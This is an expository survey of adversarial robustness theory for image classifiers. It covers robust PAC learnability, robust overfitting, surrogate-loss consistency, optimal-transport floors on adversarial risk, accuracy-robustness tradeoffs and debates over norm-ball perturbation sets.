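Learning theory also covers how many examples are enough to learn a classifier, whatever the distribution. For ordinary classification, the answer depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above a threshold" on a number line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the smaller of two points positive and the larger one negative.

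A class of classifiers is adversarially robustly PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples from any distribution, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier whose adversarial risk is within τ of the lowest in the class. The number of examples may depend on τ and δ but not on the distribution.

Without an attacker, learning a class of VC dimension v requires a number of examples proportional to (v + ln(1/δ))/τ if one of its classifiers has zero risk, and to (v + ln(1/δ))/τ² in general. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training error comes close to these rates. The natural robust version chooses the classifier with the lowest adversarial training error, and adversarial training approximates this.

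*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that this method can fail completely. A small version of the construction has 30 images, all with true label +1 and with perturbation sets that do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at ten weak points, one in the perturbation set of each of ten images. There is one classifier for every choice of ten images, and no two share a weak point. The VC dimension is 1 because two weak points of the same classifier always receive the same label, and weak points of different classifiers never both receive −1.

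Suppose that only 20 of the images ever occur. One classifier has all its weak points near the other ten, so its adversarial risk is zero. A learner that has seen ten of the 20 can avoid classifiers with weak points near those ten. But its examples don't show which of the 20 images it has not seen occur, so on average five of its classifier's weak points are near images that do, and the adversarial risk is 5/20, or 25%. For any given number of examples, a larger version of this construction produces the same failure. Montasser and colleagues combined these versions into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no amount of data makes learnable in this way.

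The failure affects every proper learner, which must return a member of the class. An improper learner can return something else, such as a majority vote. In the example, a majority vote of any three classifiers has zero adversarial risk, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any choice of perturbation sets, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

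Two papers removed that exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, matched the ordinary rate for classes that contain a classifier with zero adversarial risk. Slightly later and independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, matched it both for such classes and in general. So robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to constant factors, for every choice of perturbation sets.

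Both methods are forms of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic version, a part includes any given training example with probability one half. For each possible part, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest adversarial error on that part. It then returns the majority vote of these classifiers.

A leave-one-out argument shows why this works when some classifier has zero adversarial risk. Suppose each of the m training examples is left out in turn and the vote is tested on it, failing on q of them. For each failure, choose one altered input that causes it. At least half of the classifiers trained without a given example err on its altered input, while every classifier trained with it is right. A classifier that errs on r of these inputs must therefore have been trained on a part that omitted all r examples,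 which happens with probability at most 2⁻ʳ. Because each pattern with many errors is so rare, a large q would require many different patterns, but a class of VC dimension v can produce only about (eq/v)^v patterns on q inputs. Combining these facts gives q ≤ 60v. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because the argument uses only one altered input per example. With v = 10 and m = 50,000, the vote fails on at most 600 examples, or 1.2%.

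Robust learning can still require a lot of computation. Montasser proved that, for some classes of VC dimension v, a learner that relies on robust training as a subroutine must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times (2,047 times for v = 10), however much data it has. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, the number of runs needed grows only linearly or polynomially with v.

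### Robust overfitting

The result that an attacker does not increase the number of examples needed is about the worst case, so it is consistent with the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers on 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of about 10,000. To come within one percentage point of the best classifier, the general guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 10,000/0.01², or 100 million, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian problem above is far easier than the worst case, even though an attacker raises the number of examples it needs from one to about four.

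Neural networks pose a different problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training eventually makes networks less robust on test images while their robustness on training images continues to improve. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off. The table gives robust test error under a PGD attack:

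| Data | Norm and budget | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the error reached its minimum just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then rose. Gentler schedules smoothed the curve, but neither they nor larger networks prevented the rise. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation. Only training with additional unlabelled images improved on stopping early, and its results varied widely from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next.

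Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. Standard adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, close to the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which also used an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. In the 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, TRADES led adversarial training by 8.5 points. That lead is about as large as the effect of early stopping, so it may come more from the choice of checkpoint than from the method.

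Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its error on the test set, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic. Hoeffding's inequality can account for this by making the 95% guarantee cover every checkpoint at once. With 200 checkpoints, the margin for 10,000 images grows from 1.4 to 2.1 points. The 8.2-point rise on CIFAR-10 is too large for selection to explain. A developer who wants an unbiased final figure should choose the checkpoint using separate validation images.

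Robust overfitting can occur despite the PAC guarantee because the guarantee applies to a vote of many classifiers, each with the lowest possible adversarial training error, while adversarial training produces a single network through an approximate search. The VC dimension of a large network is also usually too high for the guarantee to give a meaningful bound with 50,000 images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce the overfitting in practice.

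### When a smooth loss leads to the right classifier

The objective of adversarial training also differs from the adversarial risk because it uses a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, instead of the zero-one loss. A surrogate is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value always drives the classification error to its lowest value too. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) examines when surrogates are consistent under attack.

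With two classes, write the loss as φ(s), where s is the score in favour of the correct class, and φ falls to zero as s grows. In ordinary classification, any convex φ that slopes downwards at zero is consistent. Under attack, φ is consistent for every distribution exactly when some score s satisfies

½·[ φ(s) + φ(−s) ] < φ(0).

No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at s and −s is never below its value at 0. The logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the two-class form of cross-entropy, is convex. It equals 0.693 at 0, and its values at 1 and −1 average 0.813.

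A function can have near-minimal adversarial logistic loss and still have a high adversarial error. Suppose both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The input then gives no information about the label, so a constant answer achieves the lowest possible error, 50%. Consider a function that equals 0.01 everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it equals −0.01. The attacker can move any positive example to the centre and keep negative examples away from it, so the function errs on every example. Yet its adversarial logistic loss is 0.698, only 0.005 above the minimum. Moving both values closer to zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

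Such cases are unusual. Frank showed earlier that, for distributions with a density, losses like the logistic loss are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique. An equivalent condition is that, under some optimal attack, the two classes are almost never equally likely at an altered input. The coin-flip example fails this condition because the classes are equally likely at every altered input.

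Other losses avoid the problem. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ, and stays there. Its average at ρ and −ρ is ½, below its value of 1 at zero. Frank also proved that, for this loss, the adversarial classification error exceeds its minimum by at most twice as much as the surrogate exceeds its own. For convex losses, the rate at which the error converges depends on the distribution.

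These results assume that the classifier can be any function, that the whole distribution is known, and that the inner maximum is computed exactly. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao et al., 2024) adds the errors due to finite data and to the limits of what a network can represent. For classification with n examples and d inputs, its bound on the excess adversarial risk is proportional to n^(−a/(2d+3a)) + ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where a measures the smoothness of the best function. With ten inputs and a = 2, the exponent is −1/13, so halving the first term takes 8,192 times as much data. The bound is far too weak to use for images with thousands of pixel values, although actual networks may learn much faster.

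### Bounds from training data for support vector methods

Training data alone can give useful bounds on adversarial risk for some simpler models. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds for support vector regression, which predicts a number by placing a band around a fitted curve. An adversarial error occurs when an allowed change can move a data point outside the band.

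Their method counts the training points that an attacker could move outside the band, plus those for which a perturbation used in training lies exactly on the band's edge. The size of the second group measures how closely the band has adjusted to the training data, which the training error alone does not capture. Two formulas convert the total into bounds on the adversarial risk, and these bounds hold for almost any distribution.

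In an example with 500 data points and a 0.01% chance of error, a band fitted without regard to attacks had a total of 24, which places its adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Adding four altered copies of each point to the training data reduced the total to 7 and the upper limit to 5.5%, but made the band 13% wider. The limits cover every allowed change, including those absent from training.

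The count still requires checking exactly whether each point's perturbation set fits inside the band. This is an easy optimisation problem for a linear model, but for nonlinear models it can be as hard as finding the inner maximum. Campi and colleagues extend the theory to a wider family of optimisation problems that penalise violated constraints, but do not provide such bounds for deep networks.

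## Comparing a result with the lowest achievable risk

A robust accuracy of 70% may come from a poor network on an easy task or from the best possible network on a hard one. If an attacker can change inputs from two classes until they are identical, no classifier can label both correctly, however much data its developers collect. The optimal adversarial risk, or floor, is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve for a given distribution and budget:

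R*(ε) = min over all f of E[ max loss(f(x′), y) ],

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, ask how far this floor lies above R*(0), the ordinary error of the best possible classifier, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. The question matters only for corrupted-instance risk, because under the error-region and prediction-change definitions some classifier always has a risk of zero.

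### The floor in the Gaussian example

In the earlier example with 100 Gaussian coordinates, the class means are 0.3 and −0.3 in every coordinate, and the classifier that takes the sign of the sum has an adversarial risk of 15.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. This is the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve. Suppose the attacker ignores the classifier and lowers every coordinate by 0.2 for class +1 and raises it by 0.2 for class −1. The altered inputs then come from Gaussians with means 0.1 and −0.1 in every coordinate. The sign of the sum is still the best way to tell the classes apart, and it errs with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Every classifier errs at least this often against this attack, so its adversarial risk is at least 15.9%.

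| Budget | Floor for any classifier | Risk of the sum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 84.1% |

At a budget of 0.3 the attacker can move both means to zero. The classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier does better than guessing. At larger budgets the sum classifier is worse than one that always gives the same answer. Pydi and Jog prove, for Gaussians under the ℓ2 norm, that the best classifier changes abruptly from a dividing plane to a constant when the budget reaches half the distance between the means. They credit Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues with the version for other norms.

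### Moving points and moving distributions

An attacker who moves every input by at most ε also moves the distribution of each class, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance measures how far. Two distributions can be thought of as piles of sand of equal weight, where one pile is to be moved into the shape of the other. Each plan for moving the sand has a greatest distance that any grain travels, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest such value over all plans. The better-known 1-Wasserstein distance uses the average distance instead of the greatest.

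The lowest achievable risk can depend on whether the budget limits how far each input moves or only the average distance. In an example adapted from Pydi and Jog, inputs from class A are always 0, inputs from class B are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the budget is 1/4. If the budget limits only the average, an attacker can spread class A evenly between 0 and 1/2 and halve every input from class B. The classes become identical, so the lowest achievable risk is 50%. An attacker who can't move any input by more than 1/4 can't do this. A classifier that answers A up to 1/4 and B above it then fails only on inputs from class B that start at or below 1/2, which gives a risk of 25%.

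Pydi and Jog later compared three formal descriptions of an attacker with budget ε:

- A transport map is a fixed rule for each class that sends every input to one altered input within ε.
- A Markov kernel is a rule that may choose the altered input at random, always within ε.
- A distributional attacker replaces the distribution of each class with any other distribution within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε.

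A transport map is a deterministic Markov kernel, and every Markov kernel produces distributions within the ∞-Wasserstein limit. The risk under transport maps is therefore at most the risk under Markov kernels, which is at most the risk under distributional attackers.

An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random when one choice is the worst, but the three risks can still fail to be equal because adversarial risk is sometimes undefined. Adversarial risk is the probability of the set of inputs that lie within ε of an error, and probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. Pydi and Jog show that this set can fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family of measurable sets, even when the region where the classifier gives each answer is a Borel set. The expectation in the definition of adversarial risk then has no value. They report that neglecting this problem has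 led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

Pydi and Jog solve this by working with a larger family of measurable sets. For the zero-one loss and any Borel decision region, the three risks then agree with each other and with the usual average of maxima. For other losses, they prove that all of these agree if the loss is upper semi-continuous, which means that wherever it jumps it takes the higher value, so some point in the perturbation set always reaches the maximum. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary network meets this condition because it is continuous. An evaluator can therefore ignore the differences, and a theorist can use whichever description makes a proof easiest.

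### How optimal transport gives the floor for two classes

Suppose there are n inputs from each of two classes. Two inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it fails on at least one of the two. If there are m conflicting pairs and no input appears in more than one of them, every classifier fails on at least m of the 2n inputs.

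For example, suppose class A contains the numbers 0, 1 and 2, class B contains 1.8, 2.5 and 5, and the budget is 0.5. Inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The pairs (1, 1.8) and (2, 2.5) both conflict, so every classifier fails on at least two of the six inputs. A classifier can fail on only 1.8 and 2, because the remaining inputs from different classes are more than 1 apart and their perturbation sets do not overlap. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 33%, although a classifier can label all six unaltered inputs correctly.

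This method always gives the exact floor for a finite set of inputs. By König's theorem in graph theory, the largest number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of inputs that a classifier must give up to remove every conflict. Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which plays the same part for general distributions, to prove that for two equally common classes

R*(ε) = ½·[ 1 − D(ε) ].

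Here D(ε) is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart, over all ways of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. It is the optimal transport cost between the two class distributions when the cost function is 1 for distances greater than 2ε and 0 otherwise. Bhagoji and colleagues had obtained a similar result slightly earlier, and Pydi and Jog later extended the formula to classes of unequal frequency.

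In the Gaussian example at a budget of 0.2, the best pairing leaves 68.3% of pairs more than 0.4 apart, which gives the floor of 15.9%. The floor reaches 50% exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. That distance is 0.6 in the example, so the floor reaches 50% at a budget of 0.3.

### Floors computed from real data

Pydi and Jog computed the lowest achievable risk for distinguishing CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs in the usual numbering). It was zero for every ℓ∞ budget up to 40/255, five times the usual budget. They report very similar results for other pairs of classes.

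They also replaced each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise around it, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. This raised the lowest achievable risk at an ℓ2 budget of 3 from zero to 25%, and they conclude that no algorithm trained with such noise can have a lower error on CIFAR-10 at this budget. But the bound applies to the noisy images, not the originals. For two clouds whose centres are the average distance apart, the best classifier errs with probability Φ(−1), about 16%, without any attack. A lowest achievable risk of 25% also implies noise with a standard deviation of about 9 in every pixel value, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

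A floor of zero on a set of images is also weak evidence, because a sample can have a far lower floor than the population it comes from. In the Gaussian example, two inputs drawn from different classes have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ of being within 0.4 of each other in all 100 coordinates. A sample of any practical size therefore contains no conflicting pairs at a budget of 0.2, so its floor is zero, while the population's floor is 15.9%. The classifier that achieves the floor on a sample can adapt to the particular inputs in it, as with training error. Pydi and Jog accept that the true distributions of images may have a positive floor even where the datasets have a floor of zero.

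With more than two classes, the perturbation sets of several inputs from different classes may share a point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, the probability of a correct answer that a classifier can guarantee for it. The weights of inputs whose sets share a point can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1. For the zero-one loss, the lowest achievable risk is 1 minus the highest possible average weight, as earlier work had established. The paper extends this to other losses, including cross-entropy, for which the lowest achievable risk is the minimum average of −ln(weight) under the same limits.

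The zero-one floor is also a valid but loose lower bound for cross-entropy. If an attacker can merge three equally common classes completely, the zero-one floor is 0.67 and the cross-entropy floor is ln 3, about 1.10. García Trillos and García Trillos computed both kinds of floor for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Checking every group of inputs that an attacker could move to the same point takes a lot of computation, so they considered groups of at most two or three. Ignoring larger groups can only lower the computed floor, so it remains a valid bound. At small budgets, limiting groups to two gave nearly the same floor as limiting them to three.

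A small change in the data can also cause a large change in the lowest achievable risk. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) place one input from each of three classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the attacker move each by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. All three inputs can reach (0, 0), so the lowest achievable risk is 2/3. If the third input starts any further left, the attacker can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the lowest achievable risk drops to 1/3.

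Because of such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with a smooth penalty. Moving an input by a distance t incurs a penalty of (t/ε)^p, for some p above 1, and the attacker maximises the error minus the penalty. An error counts for at most 1, so the attacker never gains by moving an input further than ε, and the resulting floor cannot exceed the one with a hard limit. They prove a central limit theorem for smooth penalties of this kind, provided that an associated optimisation problem has a unique solution. For large n, the floor computed from n examples is approximately normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

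That average is the mean over samples of size n, which may differ from the lowest achievable risk for the population. A second theorem removes this bias but requires adding smoothing noise to the data. Kim and Kwon also bound the excess risk of a classifier that is optimal for the sample. For inputs with d ≥ 3 coordinates, their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so it is useless in practice for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates. If bounded data effectively vary in only k directions, k can replace d, but even with k = 20, halving the main term takes about a million times as many examples.

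Infinite data would still leave a floor above the Bayes risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how large this gap can be for small ℓ2 budgets r. Write η(x) for the probability that input x belongs to the first of two classes. The size of the gap depends on how smoothly η varies, which they describe by an exponent β, and on how rarely it comes close to ½, which they describe by an exponent α. When αβ is below 1, the gap for the hardest distributions is proportional to

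r^( β(1+α)/(β+1) ).

When αβ is above 1, it is proportional to r. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, β refers to the least smooth direction.

For one-dimensional inputs with β = 1 and α = ½, the part of the excess risk due to the budget r is proportional to r^(3/4), so reducing the budget by a factor of 16 reduces this part by a factor of 8. The part due to limited data falls as n^(−1/2). With a million examples, the two parts are about equal at a budget of 0.0001, apart from constant factors. At much larger budgets, more data hardly helps. These rates describe the hardest distributions that meet the smoothness conditions, so they are not lower bounds for any particular dataset.

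### The argument that vulnerability is inevitable

Some researchers have argued that high-dimensional data make adversarial examples unavoidable. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not extremely small. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most inputs are close to an error.

Diochnos and colleagues proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of n random bits, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits in each string can raise the error-region risk to at least 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips, or 1.2% of the string.

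The proof uses the set of errors that is hardest to reach, which by a theorem of Harper consists of the strings with the fewest 1s. The number of 1s in a random string of 10,000 bits has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s have at most about 4,884. Half of all strings have 5,000 or fewer, and an attacker can move any of these into the set with 116 flips. The same number of flips is enough to move half of all strings into any other set that contains 1% of strings. Making the classifier more accurate helps little, because even at an error rate of one in a million an attacker needs only about 240 flips.

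The argument also applies to corrupted-instance risk. Suppose a classifier gives one answer for half of all strings and a second answer for the other half. With 117 flips, an attacker can then obtain either answer from about 98% of strings, so the classifier fails on at least that share whatever the labels are. Similarly, for Gaussian inputs with 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 2.33 is always enough to raise a 1% error rate to 50%, although a typical input has a norm of about 55. Pydi and Jog cite similar results for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and for data generated from a high-dimensional Gaussian.

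The theorems are sound, but they apply only to distributions that concentrate in this way, and image distributions need not. Images of cats or digits, for example, are not distributed like random pixels, which look like static. If the images of different classes form well-separated groups, an error in one group need not be close to the images in another. The choice of norm also matters. When the inputs are bits, rounding defeats an attacker who can change every bit by up to 0.4, because it restores the original values.

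Results on MNIST show that high dimension alone does not make a large risk inevitable. The network with certified training described earlier has a proven adversarial risk of at most 6.02% on the test set at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, although each image has 784 pixels. But rounding is unusually effective on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in recent comparisons is 40.39%. The lowest achievable risk there could be substantial, but no result shows that it is.

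### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

A related dispute is whether a classifier must give up ordinary accuracy to become robust. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which it must. Adding one coordinate to the Gaussian example turns it into a distribution of this type. The new coordinate equals the class (+1 or −1) with probability 95% and its opposite otherwise.

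A classifier that uses only the sign of the extra coordinate has an error of 5%, and no attack with a budget below 1 can change its answer. A classifier that uses only the sum of the other 100 coordinates has an ordinary error of 0.13%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can make those coordinates in each class follow the other class's distribution, which raises this classifier's error to 99.87%.

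No classifier can have both an ordinary error of 1% and high robust accuracy on this data. Attacked inputs from class +1 and unaltered inputs from class −1 have the same distribution over the 100 Gaussian coordinates. They differ only in the extra coordinate, which is +1 for 95% of the attacked inputs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Any given input is therefore at most 19 times as likely to arise from an attack on class +1 as from class −1 without an attack. A classifier that assigns +1 to only 1% of unaltered inputs from class −1 can assign +1 to at most 19% of attacked inputs from class +1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so an ordinary error of 1% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

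This conclusion depends on using corrupted-instance risk. The strict definition of Suggala and colleagues does not count attacks that change the true label. If the best ordinary classifier determines the true labels, an attack that reverses the evidence in 100 coordinates nearly always changes the true label, so it rarely counts. Their theorem that accuracy and robustness do not conflict is therefore compatible with this example. The conflict is real when the label records a fact about the input's source, such as a diagnosis.

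Even under the corrupted-instance definition, many distributions involve no conflict. In the original Gaussian example, the sign of the sum is the best classifier both without an attack and at every budget up to 0.3. Unequal classes can change this, as Edgar Dobriban and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose 90% of inputs come from class +1. The lowest ordinary error, 0.08%, requires answering +1 whenever the sum is above −3.7, while the lowest adversarial risk at a budget of 0.2 requires a threshold of −11.0:

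| Threshold for the sum | Ordinary error | Adversarial risk at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.7 | 0.08% | 10.4% |
| −11.0 | 0.29% | 7.0% |

Zhang and colleagues find a more general source of conflict in the shape of the decision boundary. Suppose the more likely class changes from "cat" to "dog" and back again within a narrow range of inputs. A classifier that follows these changes gets more unaltered inputs in the range right than one that ignores them, but an attacker can move inputs near either end of the range across a boundary. Ignoring the narrowest ranges therefore reduces errors under attack but increases errors on unaltered inputs.

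Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some smoothness conditions and a range of budgets, no learning method can achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best adversarial rate over all distributions that meet the conditions. The resulting increase in adversarial risk can be small. In their one-dimensional example, with a budget of n^(−1/2), requiring the best ordinary rate raises the adversarial excess risk from order n^(−3/8) to order n^(−1/3). For n = 1,000,000 examples, that is a factor of 1.8, ignoring constants. They also cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that the conflict can weaken when the data have a low-dimensional structure, as images may.

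The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary models. Yang and colleagues argued that such a gap is not inherent in the data, because the classes in the image collections they measured are far enough apart for some classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their measurements prove this for those images but not for new ones. Samples from the Gaussian example are just as well separated at a budget of 0.2, but the lowest achievable risk for the population is 15.9%.

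## What a robust accuracy figure can support: the dispute over perturbation sets

Even if an evaluator knew a network's adversarial risk at an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 exactly, with no search or sampling error, the figure would cover only altered images within distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. Whether the figure supports a claim about security, human perception or reliability in daily use depends on how well the norm ball matches the changes that matter for that claim.

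### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than 50 papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it only within a norm budget. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. Their examples of more plausible attackers have much more freedom:

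- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can compose the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.
- A thief can show a stolen phone with face recognition anything at all.
- A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

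To show how much this freedom matters, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit in a random direction and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

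A larger ε would not solve the problem, because a ball big enough to contain these changes would also contain images of other digits.

A robust accuracy figure also applies only if the attacker can't choose the starting image. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison resists attack on 75.28% of images at 8/255. If an attacker can pick from ten random images, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 94%.

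An attacker may not need to alter any images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. The same robust model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, so this takes about 16 tries on average. By this measure, it is less secure than the best ordinary model, which has an error of 0.5% and takes about 200 tries.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that a one-step gradient attack finds errors very predictably in most undefended networks. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attacks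 make up more than about 7.3% of inputs, because it makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Changes outside the ball that people would barely notice

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a wider risk. Let S(x) be the set of all images that look the same as x, or nearly so, to a person. The wider risk is

R_S(f) = E[ max loss(f(x′), y) ],

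where the maximum runs over all x′ in S(x). If the ball lies inside S(x), the risk over the ball cannot be larger than this, but it can be far smaller. Xia and colleagues draw a classifier for which the first is 0 and the second is 1.

For example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, although the shift is a large change in any of the usual norms. If a picture has vertical stripes whose columns alternate between brightness 0.4 and 0.6, moving it sideways by one column changes every value by 0.2, or 51 levels, which is more than six times the usual budget. A network could classify every image in the ball correctly and still misclassify every shifted image.

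Nobody can compute R_S because nobody can write down the set S(x). A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example. Any practical measure of perceptual distance is therefore an approximation.

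### Changes inside the ball that alter the true label

Xia and colleagues assume that the ball lies inside S(x). Tramèr and colleagues had people relabel MNIST digits altered within the budget, and found that this assumption can be false. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the model's answer has not.

Their automated procedure modifies digits without using the model. For each digit, it rotates and shifts training images of other classes to line up with it, and picks the closest one. It then changes the digit's pixels towards that image as far as the perturbation budget allows. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. In a version that limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, people gave 55 of 100 digits a new label. That version changed an average of about 26 of the 784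 pixels.

Networks trained for robustness did worse on these images than an undefended network. On the digits that people gave a new label at ε = 0.3, the undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The samples are small, since 70% of labellers had to agree on a new label and only 21 of the 100 digits met that threshold. But across a series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the training budget rose. At ε = 0.4, the network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% kept the original label on 96% of all the automatically altered digits, including many that people read as something else.

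A network can learn this behaviour because the data contain clues that are harder to change than the true label. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified problem in which the true label is the sign of one coordinate, which equals ½ or −½. A second coordinate equals 1 or −1 and matches the label in, say, 95% of the collected data. An attacker with a budget slightly above ½ can flip the sign of the first coordinate, and so the true label, but cannot flip the sign of the second. A classifier that relies only on the second coordinate therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95% at a budget of 0.99, even though the attacker can change the true label of every input. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar clue, because it is a fairly good predictor of an 8 and small changes to each pixel hardly affect it.

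For colour photographs, the evidence concerns larger budgets than usual. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. They also cite work in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. On CIFAR-10, they cite changes of 32/255 that can turn one class into another, and note that some defences aim to resist changes of that size. The objection is therefore strong for MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4 and for defences advertised as robust to unusually large budgets. At 8/255 it affects fewer images, though people failed to recognise many of the altered CIFAR-10 images in the 2024 study described earlier.

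### Transfer to other norms and other kinds of change

Training against one norm gives uneven protection against others. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks under four norms. The table gives robust accuracy for five of these networks under the largest combination of attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

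| Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both networks have the same architecture and come from the same research group. Training under ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 13 points but raised ℓ1 accuracy by 39 points.

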